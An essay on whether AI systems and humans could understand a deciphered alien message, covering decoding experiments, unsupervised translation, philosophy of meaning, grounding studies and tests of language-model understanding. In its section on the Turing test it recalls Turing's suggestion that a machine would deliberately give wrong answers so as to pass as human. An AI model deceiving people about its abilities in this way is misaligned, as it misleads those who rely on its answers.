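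This is a good argument about arithmetic, although the experiment supports it less than it seems to. Which programs come first depends on the system used to write them, and Minsky and Bobrow used one that humans invented. Evolution also doesn't work through programs in order of length. Minsky called his arguments "very weak", and he accepted that communication might be infeasible with beings who had long since stopped caring about survival or controlling their surroundings.

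He was bolder about how minds divide up the world, arguing that aliens could hardly learn if they perceived whole scenes as one continuous flow rather than as separate things. Fifty features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so unless a mind had some way of grouping features into objects, no situation would ever seem to occur twice. A learner must therefore group features somehow, but not necessarily into the objects we recognise.

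Sparseness also offers an answer to Quine, but only for a mind that begins with whole rabbits. Minsky argued that if two people could mean different things by "green" without ever noticing, one of the meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, and both people would have learned the simpler one. By the same reasoning, such a mind would take "gavagai" to mean rabbit, because it finds "undetached rabbit part" a more complicated idea. Minsky granted that sparseness fails at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. Vething, with its questions about which memories survive and who counts as a parent, is surely past that point.

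### Two million digits on Twitter

On 26 April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted an invented alien message on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to decipher it. The message was 1,902,341 binary digits long, which is 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page is a frame that shows the page size, the second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four contain pictures, each with two numbers at the top that give a length and a time.

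The clever part is how a receiver could learn the unit of length. The fourth page shows a wave, with a number close to 1.6368 × 10³⁴ above it. The message supposedly arrived as radio waves 66.3 centimetres long. If the number gives that wavelength in the aliens' unit, then

unit = 0.663 m ÷ (1.6368 × 10³⁴) ≈ 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ m

The fifth page shows one of the aliens beneath the number 6.048 × 10³⁴. Multiplying by the unit gives a height of 2.45 metres. The second number, converted similarly, gives a lifetime of 180 years.

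By the deadline of 3 June, Heller had received 305 replies, including wrong answers, requests for hints, insults and reports of unrelated contact with aliens. Sixty-six were correct solutions, submitted by 71 people, two of whom were still at school. About half of the solutions had benefited from public discussion and spoilers, one of which appeared on Reddit on 7 May. Submissions were mostly wrong before that date and mostly right after it.

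A stranger's message can be quite readable, at least when the sender is a human astrophysicist. Solvers already knew what a radio telescope and a body look like. They also had Heller's six questions, the first of which asked how tall the aliens were. Heller acknowledges that without that question, a solver might not have guessed that the number above the figure was a height. A real alien message might also have several equally plausible readings, and nobody could confirm which was correct. The art project A Sign in Space later staged a similar exercise without a list of questions.

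### Finding a picture without being told

Heller and the Arecibo astronomers chose message lengths whose factors reveal how to arrange the digits as a picture. Zenil and colleagues try to recover that arrangement from the digits even without this clue.

Take the twelve digits 100100100100. In rows of three, they make a straight vertical line:

100

100

100

100

In rows of four, the ones are scattered:

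1001

0010

0100

The method tries every width and estimates how complex each result is, roughly by how short a program could generate it. Most widths turn a real picture into something close to noise, so the right width should give an unusually simple result. To estimate complexity, Zenil and colleagues cut the array into small blocks and look up each block in a catalogue of the outputs of trillions of tiny programs. For the Arecibo message, the estimate dips at a width of 23.

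They also tried 102 photographs of various objects, and the simplest arrangement was the correct one in 80% of them. A more complex set of rules separated the correct dimensions from the others in every case, but the researchers had fitted those rules to the same 102 photographs and warn against applying them to new photographs.

Noise is a serious problem. With the Arecibo message, the dip was still just visible when about 1.5% of the digits had changed, and it disappeared with more. The method tolerated far more noise when each pixel of the original picture was enlarged to a six-by-six block, which a sender could do in advance. Compression is worse. A perfectly compressed message looks exactly like a series of coin tosses, so a receiver who doesn't know how to unpack it has almost no chance of reading it. Makers who compressed their message to save energy might have made it undecipherable.

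Zenil and colleagues say their method recovers meaning, but they define meaning as the spatial arrangement the sender intended. If the alien signal contained a drawing of vething, the method might produce a clear picture of two shapes touching, but people would still disagree about whether it showed a fight, a meal or a wedding.

### A library with no pictures

The artifact might contain only a huge amount of text that its makers wrote for each other, with no pictures or lessons. A codebreaker can solve a simple cipher by counting letters because she knows that the underlying text is English and that E is common in English. This method wouldn't work on the aliens' text because nobody knows what is common in their language.

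Counting signs can reveal structure even when their meaning is unknown. Centauri Dreams' *The Language of Contact* (2026) reports a study by Christian Bentz and colleagues of several thousand signs that hunter-gatherers carved into ivory and other objects about 40,000 years ago. The sequences carry about as much information per sign as the earliest proto-cuneiform tablets from Mesopotamia and repeat signs about as often. Writing based on speech doesn't repeat signs in this way. Bentz and colleagues established this without knowing what any of the signs meant, although the people who carved them had brains like ours.

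Unsupervised translation is an attempt to infer meaning from structure. It relies on something like a word's conceptual role, its place among other words. A program represents each word of one language as a point, placing words that occur in similar contexts close together, and then does the same for the other language. If speakers of both languages write about kings, bread and rain in similar ways, the two sets of points should have similar shapes, and rotating one should align it with the other.

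Let X be a table with one column of coordinates for each alien word, and Y the same for English. The program looks for a rotation W and a pairing P such that

WX ≈ YP

where P puts each English word in the same column as its alien partner. With even a small dictionary, W would be easy to calculate. Without one, the program guesses a rotation, pairs each rotated alien word with the nearest English word, adjusts W to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats. A bad first guess may lead nowhere. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, got a good one by training a second network to tell rotated points from real ones and choosing the rotation that fooled it.

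For English and Spanish, their method's first choice of translation was correct for about four words in five. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested it on harder pairs in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), and it got almost nothing right between English and Finnish. It also failed when the two bodies of text came from different sources, such as parliamentary debates and an encyclopaedia. Later methods did better with Finnish, but Finnish and English speakers live on the same planet and write about many of the same things.

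### Four corners of a square

Even a perfect fit may be wrong. Suppose English has four words, "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter", at the corners of a square, with each season next to the one that follows it:

spring (1, 1), summer (−1, 1), autumn (−1, −1), winter (1, −1)

Suppose four alien words also form a square. They can be paired with the four seasons in 24 ways, eight of which preserve every distance. You can match the first alien word with any season, then go round the square in either direction. For example, a quarter turn, which moves (x, y) to (−y, x), puts "spring" where "summer" was and "winter" where "spring" was. Reversing the direction requires a mirror image, which programs of this kind usually allow too.

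From the shape alone, the AI could tell that the aliens had a cycle of four things, but not which of them was the long cold. More words would narrow the options. If "snow" lies close to "winter", and a fifth alien word lies equally close to one corner of the alien square, only two of the eight maps remain, and these differ only in which alien words they match to spring and autumn. Another word could distinguish between them. Real languages have thousands of such asymmetries, which is why the method works for Spanish.

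But the fifth alien word helps only if it means something like "snow". If it means "flood", and floods come in the aliens' spring, the AI will confidently take their spring for winter. Extra words reduce the number of maps that fit, but they lead to the right one only to the extent that the two worlds are alike.

### When should it work?

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2023), Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, who had whales in mind, worked out conditions under which a translator could succeed without paired texts or similar grammar. They consider a large set of possible translators and keep those that produce plausible English, because a wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible message into nonsense.

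As a simplified example, suppose there are a million candidate translators and only one is right. If each wrong one produces obvious nonsense for half of all passages, one passage eliminates about half of them, ten leave about a thousand wrong ones, and twenty leave about one. The number of passages needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so finding the right translator can be feasible even among an immense number. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind for two simplified models of language and checked them on artificial data. In these models, errors decrease as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more in common, so a whale with a rich language would, surprisingly, be easier to translate than one with a few calls.

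For the artifact, it matters most who decides what is plausible. A model of English trained on human writing would assign a high probability to "every adult stores food before the long cold" and a lower one to "every adult merges its memories with another's before the long cold." Choosing a translator by these probabilities might therefore favor one that replaces the aliens' unfamiliar practices with familiar ones. This method automates Davidson's principle of charity and has the same weakness, because it works best on beliefs the interpreter already shares and worst on whatever is new.

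### Do good models converge?

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) reports some of the most encouraging results so far. The researchers used pairs of models that each turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. The models differed in design, size and training data, so one model's lists were useless to the other. The researchers learned to convert one model's lists into the other's without knowing of any passage that both had encoded. In the best cases, they correctly matched every one of thousands of shuffled passages.

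This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models all approach the same picture of reality as they improve, whatever data they learned from. If this is true, a model that had mastered the alien text might arrange its contents much as a model of English does.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenges some of the evidence for the hypothesis. It found that common measures of similarity between models rise with the models' size even when there is no real agreement. After correcting for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, though models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. This is a problem for laying an alien map over an English one, because finding the right rotation depends on the overall shape.

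The 2025 result is also limited as evidence about aliens in a more basic way, because all its models learned from human writing. Being able to convert between models that represent the same world in different ways doesn't show that we could do the same with a model trained on alien writing, which might describe a very different world.

### One model for English and Alienese

A thought experiment combines these questions. Astronomers receive about as much alien text as a large language model is trained on. Developers train a single model on this text, whose language they call Alienese, and an equal amount of English. The model learns to continue text in either language well. The developers then prompt it with the heading "accurate translations into English", a passage of Alienese, and the word "English". The question is whether the model would continue with a translation of the passage.

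Human languages can't settle this directly, because any large collection of English and Chinese text includes bilingual documents, dictionaries and language lessons, and nobody could filter them all out. Philipp Dufter and Hinrich Schütze came closer in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) by training small models on English and a disguised copy of English, in which every token had a new identity, so the two had no words in common. The models still learned to represent matching words in similar ways. The effect weakened when the researchers reversed the word order of the copy, when the two bodies of text were less comparable, and when the model had enough capacity to treat the languages separately.

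That last finding suggests why a single model might connect the two languages. Predicting the next token never directly rewards the model for linking an alien word with an English one. But if both civilisations write about counting, falling objects and hydrogen, the model can use the same internal machinery for both languages, and limited capacity creates pressure to do so. That pressure is weaker in a very large model. Disguised English is also the easiest possible case, because every word has an exact counterpart.

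The model would probably translate some things and not others. It should be able to translate arithmetic, and perhaps chemistry. It would translate words for everyday life to the extent that alien life resembled ours, and would probably translate "veth" as the word with the most similar place in English.

The output wouldn't show which parts were which. In the model's training, headings like that one came before fluent English, so it would produce fluent English whether or not it had made the connection. Translating the result back into Alienese wouldn't expose every error either. If the model had translated each season as the next one, translating back would reverse the mistake and restore the original text perfectly.

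A better check is to look for passages about things we can examine for ourselves. Suppose one comes out as a table of the chemical elements with the wavelengths of the light they emit. Hydrogen emits the same wavelengths everywhere, so if the numbers agree with ours to several digits, that part of the translation is almost certainly right. The developers could then use those words to test the words around them, and work outwards from there. The further they got from physics, the less they could check, so they would have trouble checking the sentence about what every adult does before the long cold.

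## Would a deciphered message about alien life be understood?

People can decode a message correctly and still not know what it means. In May 2023, as part of an art project called A Sign in Space, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a message that a small team had composed as if it came from aliens. The European Space Agency reports that a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio data. The message was a scatter of white dots on a black background. On 7 June 2024 Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter from the United States, sent the project's artist, Daniela de Paulis, the solution. The dots encoded a picture of five amino acids.

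The SETI Institute, which took part in the project, published the father's account of how he did it. The message's header gave him a rule for moving the dots. The rule divides the image into blocks of two pixels by two. If a block contains exactly one dot, that dot moves a quarter turn anticlockwise within the block. The other blocks stay the same. The boundaries between blocks then shift by one pixel, and the process repeats. After 6,625 rounds, the 625 dots form diagrams of the molecules. In his simulation, the picture lasts about a tenth of a second before the dots scatter again.

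The volunteers probably decoded the message correctly, since random dots would be unlikely to drift into five textbook diagrams and the Oregon news station KTVZ reports that the designers confirmed the solution. KTVZ also reports that the volunteers couldn't agree on what the amino acids represent. Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* describes the meaning as open-ended and invites more suggestions. We can't learn much from their disagreement about how hard a real message would be to understand, because de Paulis wanted people to find many meanings in hers. There may be no right answer, whereas the makers of the artifact presumably meant something in particular by "veth".

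### A picture of a tree

The Chaffins could recognise amino acids because chemists on Earth draw them that way. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined humans without that advantage. They live on a planet where nothing larger than mould grows, and they have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of one. They wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or some sort of animal, but never get close to the truth.

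Suppose one of them studies the picture until he has a mental image exactly like one you might have of an oak. Your image represents a tree, but Putnam held that his represents only the strange object in the picture, whatever that is. If Putnam is right, even perfect resemblance to a tree doesn't make an image about trees, just as the ant's line in the sand wasn't a picture of Churchill.

Putnam also considered a case in which spilled paint formed the picture by accident. The man would have the same image and the same puzzled thoughts, but the picture would not be of anything. Putnam used this case to answer the objection that the man's image represents a tree because a tree caused the picture and the picture caused the image.

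A causal link to real trees therefore gives the man's question "What is this?" a correct answer and makes "a building" a wrong one, though he can't detect the difference. Inherited reference did the same for the child who asked about Napoleon. But the link doesn't teach the man anything about trees. The AI's guesses about vething can be right or wrong if the makers of the artifact knew adults who vethed, but they wouldn't be about anything if the pulses turned out to come from a spinning star.

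Putnam's people could learn about trees if the spaceship came back with a botanist. It is less clear whether a message could be about something its readers could never understand, however much help they had.

### Content that humans don't have

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest that messages of this kind might come from our own machines. They call content alien if humans don't have it. Suppose people in a community start dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. It identifies one crucial factor and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an unnoticed disease, which doctors can name. But it may not fit any category such as "disease" or "violence", and people might struggle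 even to say what sort of thing it is.

Cappelen and Dever take this seriously partly because of what we want such systems for. We need a tumour classifier's output to mean "malignant" or "benign", because that was our question, but we use a data-mining system to find what our categories have missed, so its categories may well differ from ours. They add that fluent English doesn't rule out alien content, since a system could use our words to express contents of its own. An AI system may also lack whatever gives human words their meaning, such as speakers' intentions or their perception of things around them, so if its words mean anything, something else may determine what they mean.

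These are arguments that alien content is possible, and Cappelen and Dever call much of their paper exploratory. They also recognise a danger in being too permissive. Someone might claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and that the positions of its quartz crystals give it this meaning. Anyone who proposes a new source of meaning has to explain why it is better than the crystals. AlphaZero's chess concepts are a more convincing candidate for alien content than anything in a rock, but the grandmasters learned some of them.

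If no English word has the same content as an alien word, translators can still look for one with a similar function. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. On one view, a person who cries "ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it. "I am in pain" is then not strictly a translation, but a listener who treats it as one will understand well enough. Similarly, the translators could have written "breed" for "veth", though this would have left out the part about memories.

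The alternative, which Cappelen and Dever call integration, is to adopt the alien word. Letting "veth" be short for "do whatever the aliens' word means" is easy, but it would tell the translators no more than quoting the word would. You could do the same with a line of Greek you can't read. The translators want to make "veth" mean vething itself, by deferring to those who knew what vething was. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can always defer to an AI system in this way, since deferring may involve thinking that the other party knows more. This is less of a worry with the makers of the artifact, who surely knew more about vething than we do.

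### Could a whole language be beyond translation?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argues that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He holds that people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages. If someone had a completely different scheme, we therefore couldn't translate any significant part of their language, and Davidson asks what reason we could have to call it a language.

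To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to credit it with many precise beliefs and intentions, and Davidson thinks we could hardly work these out without translating what it says. He also considers whether a chain of translations could lead us to a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. If a Saturnian told us she was translating Plutonian, we would be relying on our own translation of Saturnian to know she had said so, and we might begin to wonder whether that translation was correct.

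Perhaps something could count as a language because of how it relates to the world, whether or not we can translate it. One suggestion is that a language organises the world. Davidson replies that you can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. If the aliens' language sorts the same things as ours, we have somewhere to start translating. Another suggestion is that a language fits all possible evidence. For Davidson, this just means that what its speakers believe is true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he doesn't think we understand truth in a language apart from translation. To say when "Es regnet" is true, for example, we have to state the condition in our own words.

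That last step is the weakest. I may be unable to state what would make a Plutonian sentence true, but it doesn't follow that nothing would. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a good reason to doubt this step in 1986. He imagined a species whose members all have the mind of a nine-year-old for life. We can translate their language, but they could never understand general relativity. If one of them argued that no concepts could lie beyond their language, she would be wrong, and we could be in the same position compared with some other species.

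Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds would understand us when we talked about lunch or the weather, so translation between us would fail only in part. That is fair, but partial failure is enough to cause trouble for someone reading an alien message. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent word or phrase in another. He thinks we can make sense of such a gap when we can translate most of what surrounds it. The English version of the artifact's message, with its one untranslated word, is an example.

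Davidson denies that partial failure could show that the aliens have a different conceptual scheme rather than just different beliefs. Suppose the aliens write that an adult who vethed long ago is still alive in its offspring. The translators could credit them with a strange belief about death or with a different concept of being alive. Davidson thinks no evidence could settle which description is right. But a reader who can't follow how the aliens use "alive" has failed to understand something under either description.

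Cappelen and Dever make two other replies. The first is that even someone who uses Davidson's method of interpretation might find that a creature sorts things intelligently, but in a way that matches no human category. The second is that the method relies on the creature's beliefs and desires, which an AI system might not have. This may be right about some machines, but it doesn't apply to the artifact's makers if they had beliefs and desires as we do.

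### Bats and a black-and-white room

Nagel thought people born blind can't understand colour, and so are a real example of people who can't grasp a concept others have. John Locke had thought the same. *Aligning sensations* quotes his story from 1690 about a studious blind man who, after much effort, announced that he now knew what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke's blind man could learn many facts about scarlet without knowing what it is like to see it. Nagel made this problem famous in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. You might learn exactly how this works and imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that would only tell you what it would be like for you to live as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. He thought there might be facts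 about experience that humans could never state or understand. He also suggested trying to develop concepts that could explain to a person born blind what seeing is like, though he didn't expect them to capture everything.

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. By watching a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it. One day she leaves the room, sees a ripe tomato, and seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, she didn't know everything before, and Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical.

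David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who has read everything about cycling gains an ability by learning to ride. This explains why no book could have taught her what she learns. But the account seems incomplete, because a person who can't form mental images may still know what red is like while she is looking at it, so being able to imagine red can't be essential.

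The same disagreement applies to vething. If Jackson is right, there may be a fact about what vething is like that the message can't convey to the AI. If the ability reply is right, the AI could know every fact about vething and lack only certain abilities, such as imagining it. On either view, a human reader has the same problem. Mary was better placed than both of them. As *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out, she saw the greys in her room with her cones, the same cells people use to see colour. A human reader at least has memories, but it is unclear whether remembering one life gives any idea of what it is like to merge two.

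### What people born blind know about colour

Locke underestimated how much blind people can learn about colour from what others say. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people for *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Barratt describes the experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021). When asked for a common colour of a banana, only half of the blind participants said yellow, while almost all the sighted ones did. The blind participants would have done badly if knowing about colour meant only knowing facts like this.

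The blind participants did much better when they had to reason about colour. Like the sighted participants, they thought that two strawberries would probably be the same colour, as would two stop signs, but that two books might well differ. The researchers then asked both groups to imagine an undiscovered civilisation on a remote island, with objects that were new to everyone taking part. The islanders had green gems called "Enly" that they used for power, and yellow devices called "Kanpa" for spraying odourless chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to be the same colour. The two groups again gave similar answers, which depended on whether the object was natural and, if people had made it, on whether its colour served a purpose.

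They couldn't have remembered these answers, since the objects didn't exist. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning about real products. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various things were likely to have. A fairy-tale book, for example, needs many colours to appeal to children, but an instruction manual doesn't. The researchers also asked a text-only version of GPT-4 the same questions.

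The researchers measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of answers rank the objects in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. The figure for blind people was 0.59. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of about 0.5 with each group's. Blind people often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as catching a child's eye. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but it wrote of the manual that "most I've seen" have a base colour, although it had never seen one.

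Hauptman and colleagues also compared the objects in pairs, such as the fairy-tale book and the manual, by how many more colours people gave one than the other. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.6 with blind people's but only at 0.23 with sighted people's, which is low enough to be due to chance. This may mean that the model and the blind participants had learned similar things from language, but the result is tentative because there were only 30 pairs.

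Blind people's knowledge of how things look still has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in one study both blind and sighted people judged elephants to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind people's brains respond differently to words like "rainbow" than to either abstract words such as "freedom" or words for things they can perceive, such as "rain". So learning about rainbows from language seems to give them more than a definition, but not quite the understanding they have of rain.

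### What language models get from text

A model trained only on text lacks the touch, hearing and body that a blind person can relate words to. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of human concepts such a model can recover. They used two large surveys of what people associate with English words. In one, 829 people gave general ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and by moving each of five parts of the body.

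Xu and colleagues asked four models from 2023 the same questions about roughly 4,400 words that appeared in both surveys. When they asked how far the models themselves experienced things through the senses, they got replies that the models had no bodies. They therefore asked how far human beings experience them, so the study tested the models' knowledge of people.

For each kind of rating, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the kinds of rating for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

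| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare for the senses and movement than for the general ratings, which makes a shortfall harder to detect and the drop across the table more striking. They suggest that people may write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

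GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for ratings closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved, but only 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM. GPT-4 even matched people on touch, perhaps because you can also see much of what you can feel about an object.

GPT-4's improvement may not come from images, because the two GPT models differed in other ways too. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore account for much of the improvement.

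More recent results are mixed. Qiu (2025) reports that concepts organised much like ours can emerge from predicting language alone, and that they closely fit people's judgements and brain activity. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including frontier ones, by having them list the properties of abstract concepts in their own words. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But the researchers also found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside some of Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore have information about how people experience something but not bring it up as a person would, and a test that asked only for ratings might miss this.

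### Two readers of "veth"

Suppose the English version of the message defines vething as a merging of memories. The message's content is then hardly alien in Cappelen and Dever's sense, and both a human reader and the AI could work out much more from it. For example, if vething is meant to carry knowledge through the long cold, adults might look for partners who know different things, and secrets might be hard to keep after vething. Blind people used this sort of reasoning about the Enly gems, and it doesn't require firsthand experience.

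But the islanders in that experiment were human, so everyone could guess what they wanted from a gem or a cleaning device. The makers of the artifact may have wanted things that no reader would think of. Perhaps they veth because they cannot bear to remember alone, and carrying knowledge through the cold is only a side effect.

The human reader's advantage is mostly in understanding the rest of the sentence, because she has been cold. If the message describes adults whose limbs grow too stiff to dig, she can remember fumbling with a button in winter. The AI has read thousands of accounts of numb fingers, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge about bodies and movement is the hardest kind for a model to get from text. Her experience could also mislead her into assuming the aliens dislike the cold, when they may enjoy it. The AI could make the same mistake, since the people who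 wrote its training text mostly didn't enjoy the cold.

The human reader and the AI are in much more similar positions when it comes to "veth" itself, and both are worse off than a blind person learning about red. A blind child grows up among people who see colours, mention them constantly and answer her questions. The human reader and the AI have only one message. Its makers may have left out whatever every adult on their world already knew, and neither reader can ask them what veth was like.

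## How can understanding be tested on material outside training?

Suppose the human reader and the AI each write a page explaining what vething is, and the AI's page is clearer. The AI may still not have understood the message better. A teacher can judge pupils this way because long experience shows that they can rarely explain clearly what they haven't understood. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems, and some of their failures suggest that they can sometimes write a clear explanation without understanding it.

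### Turing's test and Block's machine

Alan Turing's 1950 paper describes his child machine but is better known for a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators often guess wrong. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short versions of this test under controlled conditions.

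Turing's test checks whether a machine can pass for human, which isn't the same as understanding. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing explained that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Failing the test doesn't show a lack of understanding, since one of the makers of the artifact might learn excellent English and still fail because it had no human childhood to talk about.

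Passing doesn't prove understanding either, as Ned Block argued in 1981. He imagined a machine with a table of every possible conversation of a certain length, in which programmers had written a sensible reply at every point. The machine just looks up what the interrogator has typed so far and prints the reply next to it. It could pass the test, but it seems to understand nothing.

Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator types 500 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, the number of possible inputs is

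30⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁷³⁸

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's example shows that good conversation and understanding are different things, but a machine that could actually exist would need some method much shorter than a table. Language models do have such methods. As Millière and Buckner point out, they memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they write text that was not in their training data.

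A model could still have a partial lookup table. If the exam questions were in its training text, it could look up those answers and use a different method, better or worse, for everything else.

### When the exam is in the textbook

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles in which a grid of coloured squares changes according to a hidden rule. A language model receives the grids as numbers. The foundation gave some of its older puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 in a prompt that didn't name the puzzles or say which colour each number stood for (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In its reasoning, the model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code the puzzles use.

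The foundation had kept the test puzzles secret, so Gemini probably hadn't memorised the answers. But the foundation believes developers had trained their models, intentionally or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A model can write puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After a few million of these, almost any puzzle of that type, including the secret ones, will resemble one it has trained on.

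Being outside the training data is a matter of degree. Sceptics often say models do well on problems that lie between the examples they have seen and badly on problems beyond them. Their best evidence is that a trivial change in wording sometimes makes a model fail a task it had seemed to master.

But the same caution applies to failures. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A pianist with a broken finger plays a sonata badly but hasn't forgotten it. A model can likewise have an ability but fail a test of it for an unrelated reason, such as the test's design. Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled tests with new material, along with the kind of study of a model's internals that revealed the Othello board.

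### Defining a haiku and writing one

Some failures are hard to explain as bad luck. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

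Potemkin understanding is named after Potemkin villages, façades that look like a real settlement. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, and a question about the middle line will expose it.

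To put this precisely, let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a correct definition or example of the concept, and 0 if they don't. Let f\* be the correct interpretation. A small set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it matches f\* on all of S but not everywhere. It passes an exam that no human could pass without understanding the concept, but it doesn't understand the concept.

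The researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. This table gives the proportion of wrong answers on these tasks after a correct definition.

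| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports the error rate for recognition as 0.55 rather than 28% because it doubles the rate so that 1 means pure guessing. Newspaper readers who saw "55%" could easily have thought the models were wrong more often than right.

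One definition may be too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to some recognition questions, but this helped only a little. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 93% of the time would answer ten in a row correctly less than half the time, so many competent people would fail this standard too.

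The lack of a human comparison is a more serious weakness. The researchers claim that no person would combine these right and wrong answers, but they support this with examples of mistakes that seem inhuman, not with results from people who did the same tasks. Many people can state the rule for "who" and "whom" and then break it in the next sentence. The models also receive pieces of spelling and no sound, so some of their failures at rhyme may have little to do with whether they understand the concept.

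Another of their tests doesn't need an answer key. A model produces either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later has to say which it is. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. This suggests that self-contradiction isn't a permanent feature of language models.

A broader version of the test gave a less encouraging result. Models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them, sometimes slightly wrongly on purpose, and then marked their own answers. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. About a third of the time, o3-mini's marks didn't match whether its answers were meant to be right or wrong, which was no better than the average model. The researchers describe this as a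 lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model might also approve its own mistakes. But a model that is bad at writing slightly wrong answers on purpose would seem to misunderstand a topic even if it understood it.

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates don't describe current models. A result from July 2026 suggests that a milder form of the problem may remain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. However, the model failed to work out new rules, not to apply a rule it had just explained.

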